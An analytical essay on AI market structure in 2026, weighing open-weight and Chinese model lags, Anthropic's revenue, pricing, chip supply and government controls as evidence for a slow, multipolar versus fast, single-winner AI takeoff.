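Individual releases show how unevenly open-weight models catch up. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.4. That was higher than any model available before Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, so on the stricter test Kimi was five months behind. In June another Chinese company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2, which scored 152.7, still below Gemini 3 Pro's 153.4. The best open-weight model had improved, but the lag had grown to seven months. A model only one point better would have cut the lag by several weeks.

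Epoch gives two reasons why its figures may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving public scores. The leading laboratories also don't release all their best models. For example, according to the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic announced in April that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and selected partners were using it before the public could. An early version of the model appears in Epoch's July data without a score, so it could not have counted as a leader.

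Lags also vary by subject. Epoch AI's *Jaeho Lee* page includes an October 2026 finding that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The best of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, could still turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. The six-to-seven-month estimate, too, may leave out the strongest systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, was available only to approved security customers.

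### American and Chinese models

Every model that led Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Epoch found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The laboratories that led in the first half of 2026 were also American, so the frontier has had one winner throughout if we count by country instead of by company.

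Chinese models trail by an average of seven months and open-weight models by four, even though the best open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese. The averages differ partly because they cover different periods. The seven-month figure goes back to 2023, and American companies such as Meta also released open-weight models in those years. The four-month figure also depends on Epoch's generous test, and the stricter test gives six months.

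The next table gives the highest scores of eight laboratories in Epoch's July 2026 data. The last column converts each gap into months at 15 points a year, so it is approximate.

| Laboratory | Model | Score | Behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 1 week |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 5 months |
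| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 6 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 9 months |

The four American laboratories are ahead of the four Chinese ones, but not by a wide margin. Alibaba was about a month behind Meta and Google, which were five months behind OpenAI. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was competing with the best models, which shows that a company can make up such a gap within months.

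Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual review of the field, nevertheless describes the performance gap between American and Chinese models as effectively closed. This can be compatible with Epoch's figures, because a small difference in performance can take months to make up. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 when it came out in May 2026, only 5% below the leader, but an American model had passed 153.2 six months earlier. The percentage has little meaning because Epoch's scale doesn't start from a natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the difference to less than 1% without changing how long Alibaba needed to catch up.

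A ranking based on people's preferences could make the gap look even smaller. Suppose users compare answers from the best American and Chinese models and prefer the American one 53% of the time. The two are practically equal for everyday questions, but the same users might see a large difference on a difficult programming task that only the American model can finish. The period covered also matters, because a review of the latest models can find a narrow gap while Epoch's average still includes a time when the gap was fourteen months.

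The difference in performance is probably the better guide for a company choosing a chatbot. But whether a leader could use its advantage before others have it depends more on how many months they take to catch up.

### Sales

Anthropic's sales show how quickly a company's position can change. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company returned to an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 while its revenue rose to $17 billion. That is more than the roughly $13 billion OpenAI had expected for all of 2025.

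Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives more precise figures from a filing Anthropic made before offering its shares to the public. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up 47% from $11.56 billion in the second quarter. The nine-month total of $33.24 billion implies first-quarter revenue of $4.72 billion, so revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, about 3% of revenue.

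The company's net loss was much larger, at $23.29 billion. Most of its net loss over the first nine months came from changes in the estimated value of convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and related liabilities, so the net loss is weak evidence about whether selling AI is profitable.

Calculating a concentration index requires every seller's share, but Anthropic's revenue alone sets a minimum for any given market size. A market counts as highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, and a single firm with 42.4% of sales contributes that much. Anthropic's sales would therefore make the market highly concentrated unless customers spent more than about $40 billion on AI models that quarter. If two competitors each sold as much as Anthropic, the market would have to be larger than about $69 billion to stay below the threshold, even if all the other sellers were tiny.

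Both limits depend on what we count as the market. Including web searches answered by AI, for example, would make the market larger and reduce Anthropic's share.

Revenue and usage can also give very different shares. If open-weight models handled 30% of the text at a tenth of the price, roughly as Demirer and colleagues found, they would receive only 4% of the spending:

(0.3 × 0.1)/(0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.04.

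If three companies split the closed part of this market equally and six split the open-weight part equally, the concentration index would be about 1,780 when measured by text, just under the threshold, and about 3,070 when measured by spending. The division between companies is invented, but the example shows how followers with low prices can reach many users without taking much of the leaders' revenue. Neither calculation includes businesses that run open-weight models on their own computers and may pay the developer nothing.

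Ranking AI tools by number of users gives a different order. In surveys by Epoch and the polling company Ipsos in March and April 2026, Claude was the only AI tool whose use grew significantly. Its use rose by over 40% but remained far behind ChatGPT's. Claude's users were also unusually well off, with about 80% of weekly users having household incomes of at least $100,000 a year, compared with 37% for Meta AI. A company with fewer but richer users may earn more per user, especially if those users also choose software for their employers.

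More than 11,900 business customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. About 250 brought in at least $10 million each. Anthropic's net revenue retention was roughly 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as the year before. Total revenue grew about 13-fold over the same period. If the retention figure represents all its customers, about 70% of the latest year's revenue came from customers it already had.

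This could make it harder for competitors to win those customers, since a company that spends nine times as much on Claude has probably built more of its work around it. More than half of Anthropic's customers in the $100,000 group now use both its developer platform and at least one of its applications, compared with about 30% at the end of 2025. But high retention during a boom doesn't show whether customers would stay if a competitor became clearly better.

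### Prices

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each priced a new model below an earlier version. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than Fable 5.1. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November at 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Each company had reason to expect customers to compare its new model with the other's.

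Over a longer period, some frontier prices have risen. In August 2025, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens for GPT-5, then the highest-scoring model on Epoch's index. Fable 5.2 costs more than six times as much, though it can also do much more.

The price of a token is also a poor measure of what a customer pays, because models need different numbers of tokens for the same job. On one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra produced 22% fewer output tokens than its predecessor. Combined with the 20% price cut, that makes the output about 38% cheaper per task. OpenAI also estimates that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra costs about 5% as much per task as Fable 5.2 while scoring 5.5 percentage points higher. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI's score covers all 122 tasks while Anthropic's covers 113, and the two models ran at different reasoning settings.

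Meta charges $0.10 per million input tokens for Muse Ember, an eightieth of Fable 5.2's price. Meta designed it to do repetitive work that a larger model plans. Thinking Machines Lab and Baidu also released low-cost models at about the same time, and Baidu let anyone download its model. Kan and colleagues think many tasks already aren't worth the cost of Fable 5.2, which leaves plenty of work for cheaper models.

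But the leaders compete for that work too. OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, came within half a percentage point of Astra on a programming test at about a fifth of the cost per task. Leaders can therefore sell an expensive model to customers who need the best and a cheap one to everyone else. An open-weight developer that hopes to profit from last year's abilities has to compete with these cheaper models.

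### Chips, factories and data centres

The markets that supply AI developers are more concentrated than the market for models. Nvidia sells more AI chips than any other company, though Google and Amazon design their own. Most chip designers rely on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, to make their most advanced chips. ASML is the only company that makes the machines TSMC uses to print the finest patterns on chips.

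| Layer | Who sells it | What that means for concentration |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | At least eight laboratories within about nine months of the leader in mid-2026 | Many sellers, but far fewer with the newest abilities |
| Cloud computing | A few very large companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Developers can switch, but few suppliers can serve the biggest |
| AI chips | Nvidia, plus chips that cloud companies design for themselves | One leading seller with some large rivals |
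| Advanced chip manufacturing | Mostly TSMC | Close to a single seller |
| Machines for printing the finest patterns on chips | ASML | A single seller, with an index of 10,000 |

A count of AI laboratories can therefore overstate the number of independent competitors. If eight developers all depend on one chip manufacturer, an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan could hold them all back at once. This would not necessarily change who leads, because they would all lose access to new chips at the same time, and those that already owned the most chips would be in the best position.

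The suppliers also receive much of the money that customers spend on models. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, or 56% of its revenue for the period. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion in future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is more than 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so it can meet these commitments only if it keeps growing or finds outside money.

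Google is one of the partners in those arrangements, although its Gemini models compete with Claude. If a customer switches from Gemini to Claude, Google loses a sale but may earn some of the money back by providing the computers that run Claude. A concentration index for models would not reflect this connection, because it would count Google and Anthropic as separate competitors. Amazon, another of Anthropic's partners, can also profit from AI without having the best model.

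Few companies can afford to supply computing power on this scale. The June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud and data-centre companies together invested $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion the previous quarter. Their investment had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, and Epoch expected it to reach $770 billion for the year and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, would cover less than a tenth of the $770 billion.

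Those companies have more bargaining power when computing is scarce. In the same issue, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the number of tokens the world's computers can produce is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. If supply and demand started equal, demand would be about three times supply after a year. The demand estimate is rough. Such a gap also could not last, because prices would rise or customers would have to wait.

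The price cuts in November suggest that developers had found ways to serve customers with less computing, or were willing to accept lower profits to attract them. A severe shortage of computers could still help smaller developers, since the leaders might have to turn customers away. But smaller developers need computers too, and a cloud company that is short of them can decide which of its customers, including its own AI laboratory, gets them first.

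## Whether today's markets point to a slow takeoff with many players

The case for a slow takeoff with many players starts from how AI markets behave now. The leading laboratories are close rivals, free models follow a few months behind, prices keep falling, and benchmark scores have climbed fairly steadily. AI has become a huge business under these conditions, and no one has turned a lead into lasting control. A sudden single winner would require several of these patterns to break at once, so it seems safest to forecast that they will continue.

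The technology writer Ramez Naam argued much of this case in 2026, in *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*. He counted 14 changes of leading model among four companies in twelve months, including four in about four weeks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's index, however, records far fewer changes in which laboratory leads. Naam estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind and reported that the price of using AI had fallen by as much as 100-fold in less than a year. He saw no network effects that would tip the market, and no company that had turned a lead in ability, sales or usage into faster progress.

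Naam also doubts that AI will improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, but he lists that as a separate claim. One of his reasons is that scaling up today's methods won't be enough without algorithmic breakthroughs. That reason is in tension with his forecast of many winners, because one laboratory might make such a breakthrough and keep it secret.

Anyone who uses the market evidence to support both claims is making two inferences, one to "slow" and one to "many".

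### How far the evidence can move a belief

Evidence supports a forecast only to the extent that it is likelier if the forecast is true than if it is false. Suppose someone thinks a slow, multipolar future is exactly as likely as all the alternatives together. They would expect close competition today with probability 0.9 if that future is coming, and 0.7 if it isn't. On seeing close competition, they should raise their belief from 50% to

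(0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 56%.

These numbers are illustrative. The 0.7 is high because most scenarios with a single winner allow for a close race beforehand. The next table splits the alternatives into three equally likely futures whose probabilities of close competition average 0.7.

| Future | Starting belief | Chance of close competition today | Updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, many winners | 50% | 0.9 | 56% |
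| Fast, many winners | 17% | 0.9 | 19% |
| Fast, one winner | 17% | 0.7 | 15% |
| Slow, one winner | 17% | 0.5 | 10% |

The slow monopoly gets the lowest probability because a firm that will gradually take over the market would probably have started to pull away by now, whereas one that will win through a sudden jump could still be level with its rivals.

With these numbers, this person's probability of many winners rises from 67% to 75%, while their probability of a slow takeoff stays at 67%. If close competition had a 0.6 chance of appearing before a single winner emerged, whether the takeoff was fast or slow, their probability of a slow takeoff would rise to 69%, and only because they already thought that slow takeoffs usually have many winners.

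Cheap followers help to cause both close rivalry and low prices, so treating close rivals, cheap followers, falling prices and steady progress as four independent pieces of evidence counts some of the same evidence several times. If each piece were as strong as the one in the example, this mistake would take the original 50% to 73%.

Evidence would change belief more if it were unlikely under the alternatives. For instance, the probability that rivals are still level after AI has taken over most AI research might be 0.9 under a slow takeoff with many players and 0.2 under the alternatives. Seeing that would raise an even prior to 82%. Today's competition would also be stronger evidence if a single winner could emerge only through something visible early, such as a network effect among users.

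### From steady progress to a slow takeoff

Part of the evidence for steady progress has already weakened. On 5 November 2026, after an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, and thought Anthropic's use of AI in research probably explained most of the current speed-up.

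In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change in the rate of progress. Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that account. People who inferred a slow takeoff from public scores were therefore missing the latest and most informative results.

METR's finding has limits too. METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It studied one company and tasks with clear specifications, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

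In interviews and informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported being about 12 times as productive with its best internal model, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If these figures are close to right, a twelvefold gain in individual productivity only doubled the pace of progress, which suggests that something other than labour was holding research back.

A doubled pace is also compatible with a slow takeoff. Even if the pace doubled again every year, it would not reach 16 times the old rate until 2029.

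The more serious weakness in the inference is that people did most of the research during the period of steady progress. Many who expect a fast takeoff think it will begin only once AI can do that work, so smooth progress before then doesn't contradict them. *Foom & Doom 1*, which defends the older view, complains that most AI safety researchers place a sudden local takeoff somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". People still direct the research, so today's markets can't have falsified a prediction about what happens once AI takes it over.

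That change may be several years away. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave mid-2028 as his median date for AI that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than give up. His colleague Eli Lifland's median was mid-2030. Both dates were earlier than in their previous forecast, partly because AI coding had improved faster than they expected.

Automated research would not necessarily cause an explosion either. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* reports that Anthropic's models now beat people at speeding up AI training when both have the same limited time, but that the evidence is less clear for research taste, the ability to choose promising ideas.

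*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies another obstacle, the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. Growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If a laboratory always needs three months to train and test a model before the model can help build the next one, it gets four generations a year, however good each model is. Progress could still be faster than exponential, which might be fast enough for one laboratory to overwhelm everyone else.

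### From close rivals to many winners

Market evidence bears more directly on the number of winners, but it may again leave out the best models. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 (METR's Models 2, 3 and 4) and had released none of them when METR's report came out. Model 2 was at least three months old by then. If every closed laboratory keeps its best model private for three months, the gaps between those laboratories don't change, but an open-weight developer that seems four months behind them is actually seven months behind, unless it also has a better private model.

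If one laboratory holds back more than the others, outsiders will miss its lead entirely. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates how large a hidden jump in capability could be, using the benchmark scores of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced this model two months after releasing Opus 4.6 but initially kept it from the public. The estimated jump is from 12 hours to 87 in the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The 87-hour figure was converted from another scale, not measured directly. Outsiders could make the estimate only because Anthropic chose to publish the scores.

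Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that even the public market has two leaders, not many. It describes a feedback loop at OpenAI and Anthropic in which success attracts investment, customers and talented staff, which bring more success. Neither company needed self-improving AI for this, but the loop may now get stronger because a laboratory's engineers can use its best coding agent before anyone else. The essay estimates that Chinese developers are about eight months behind in practice and suggests that they rely heavily on American models, for instance as a source of training data.

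The essay, published in the second quarter of 2026, said that Google couldn't keep pace with the two leaders but cautioned against ruling it out. Google was back among the best by November.

#### Who pays for the competition

The market may also have more sellers than it can support, because investors are covering losses. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on the newest models, and each developer has to spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier. In the Cournot model, three developers would each earn about $11 billion before that expense, just enough to cover it. Five would each earn $4 billion and lose $6 billion. All five could still compete for years if investors covered the losses in the hope of owning one of the last three.

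The AI market may not be that fragile. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was only about 3% of its revenue, and its initial public offering in November raised $81 billion, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That would cover losses at the third-quarter rate for about 36 years, though it is only 9% of what Anthropic has committed to spend, mostly on computing. Google can pay for Gemini out of its advertising revenue for as long as it chooses. If weaker developers leave the market, it could take a long time.

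Subsidies can't explain most of the fall in prices, because a seller that used to break even would have to absorb 99% of its costs to cut a price 100-fold by subsidy alone. Most of a fall that large must come from cheaper production. But a monopolist would also find cheaper ways to produce, and might pass on some of the savings to sell more. Falling prices for last year's abilities are therefore weak evidence that there will still be several sellers in ten years.

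#### What a lag of a few months is worth

Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that being first with electricity, cars or computers made some people rich but hardly changed the balance of power. A country two years behind in an ordinary technology has a slightly worse version of it. But in a fast takeoff, a rival with a six-month lead could develop fusion power and starships overnight.

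The same applies to open-weight models' four-month lag. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year on Epoch's index, a four-month lag is a gap of 5 points. At ten times that pace, it would be a gap of 50 points, roughly as much as the best score has risen since GPT-4's release. The lag would stay at four months only if copying didn't speed up along with invention, and Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about whether it would.

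If all AI developers accelerate together, the lag in months between them may matter less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that this was starting to happen across the industry. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he knows less about his rivals' laboratories than about his own. If he is right about them, competition might continue while the takeoff becomes fast, and today's close competition would be no reason to expect a slow takeoff.

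The result would be different if only some laboratories sped up. A rival that kept to its old pace while Anthropic moved 1.9 times as fast would fall behind by almost 11 months of old-pace progress every year. Google's return to the front in the autumn suggests that no gap of that size has opened between the two companies' released models.

Anthropic, however, has withheld exactly what is driving its speed-up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the information was commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster, and he presented the secrecy partly as a safety measure. The secrecy also slows diffusion, and slow diffusion is one of the conditions for a single winner. Naam was right in early 2026 that no company had publicly shown it could turn a lead into faster progress.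 METR's report comes close to showing this for Anthropic, though it leaves open whether rivals sped up as much.

### Concentration by government

Governments can reduce the number of sellers even without fixed costs or network effects. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns. Anthropic withdrew the models and restored them on 1 July.

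Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the United States now licenses advanced models in practice, although the executive order describes a voluntary framework and disclaims any licensing requirement. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The June order hit one of the market's leaders, so in the short run it helped competitors. A lasting system of informal permission would probably favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers, the tests and a few weeks without sales. It would also concentrate control in the government, even if many firms kept developing models. A government that sees new models early and decides who else may use them could have abilities that nobody can buy. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a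 dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations.

China could also restrict the supply. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports.

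This matters for Naam's argument because most of the open-weight models that keep pressure on American companies are Chinese. If Beijing stopped new releases, people could keep the models they had downloaded, but those models would fall a month further behind each month unless developers elsewhere replaced them. A four-month lag would grow to sixteen months after a year. The draft doesn't go that far, but a market that depends on two governments' permission could become concentrated quickly even if AI improved slowly.

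### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. WSOC-TV reports that he called the delay substantial because leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

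The delay is a small natural experiment on whether a leader that waits falls behind for good. If leads compound through self-improvement, Anthropic should lose more than six weeks and keep losing ground afterwards. If each lab follows the same path at the same speed, Anthropic should stay about six weeks behind where it would have been. If labs learn a lot from one another, Anthropic should make up some of the time by copying what its rivals do in the meantime.

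Six weeks of progress adds less than 2 points on Epoch's index at the recent pace, or about 3.5 at double that pace. Models have typically led for only about seven weeks, so Anthropic could lose first place this winter and regain it in the spring even if the delay has no unusual effect. The result will be informative only if Anthropic falls behind by much more than 3 or 4 points or fails to recover over the following year.

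The delay is also a mild intervention, since Anthropic's other research continues. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a simulation in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's separate experiment of waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research would have more effect if it continued throughout takeoff.

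| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges. The short wait has a larger effect than the long delay because it applies to every new model and keeps each one out of the research that produces the next until the wait ends. Each generation therefore takes at least as long as the wait, so with a 90-day wait a laboratory could produce only about four generations a year.

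OpenAI already tried a different kind of pause on 28 September, when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the top two models in November. OpenAI evidently stayed among the leaders despite halting a release, but it would have lost more by halting research.

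Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors apparently didn't expect the delay to make it lose the market, although a share price can move for many reasons on a single day. People inside the laboratories worry more about waiting. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter saying that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The letter, which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to support international work on tools for slowing all frontier AI development at once.

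In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. He also thinks that being ahead makes it easier to pull other companies towards safer practices but speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic loses ground after a delay, its rivals will have a reason not to copy it.

How long a leader can safely wait depends on which rivals are behind it. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American lead over China is long enough for reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. We can't tell from a six-week delay how long a leader can safely wait.

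### Observations that would separate the four outcomes

| Outcome | What to expect before it arrives |
|---|---|
| **Fast, one winner** | One laboratory's research speeds up and its rivals' doesn't. Its lead grows in months as well as in points, and it stops selling its best model. |
| **Fast, many winners** | Several laboratories speed up at about the same time. The gaps between them grow in points but stay the same or shrink in months. |
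| **Slow, one winner** | Progress stays near its old pace while one firm's share of spending rises for years. Competitors leave when their funding runs out, and prices then go up. |
| **Slow, many winners** | Progress stays near its old pace, even with AI doing most of the research. Several firms make a profit without new money from investors. |

The most useful measurement would be how many months one laboratory's best unreleased model is ahead of another's. Outsiders can't currently calculate this. METR obtained training dates and scores for Anthropic's private models, so an evaluator with similar access to OpenAI and Google could work out who was ahead and by how much. It could publish the answer without revealing anyone's methods. Repeating this every few months would show whether the laboratories were accelerating together or one was pulling away.

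Revenue is easier to observe but also easier to misread. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up partly because Anthropic became a larger part of it. If one firm starts with $90 million and triples its revenue every year, while another starts with $10 million and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, even though neither firm's growth rate has changed.

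Todd therefore asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it brings in most of the revenue. Its 47% growth in the third quarter of 2026 would compound to less than fivefold over a year. Sustained growth above tenfold would have suggested a faster takeoff. The slowdown is weaker evidence for a slow one, because a company short of computers can't meet all its customers' demand, and one that expects a fast takeoff may prefer to use its computers for its own research.
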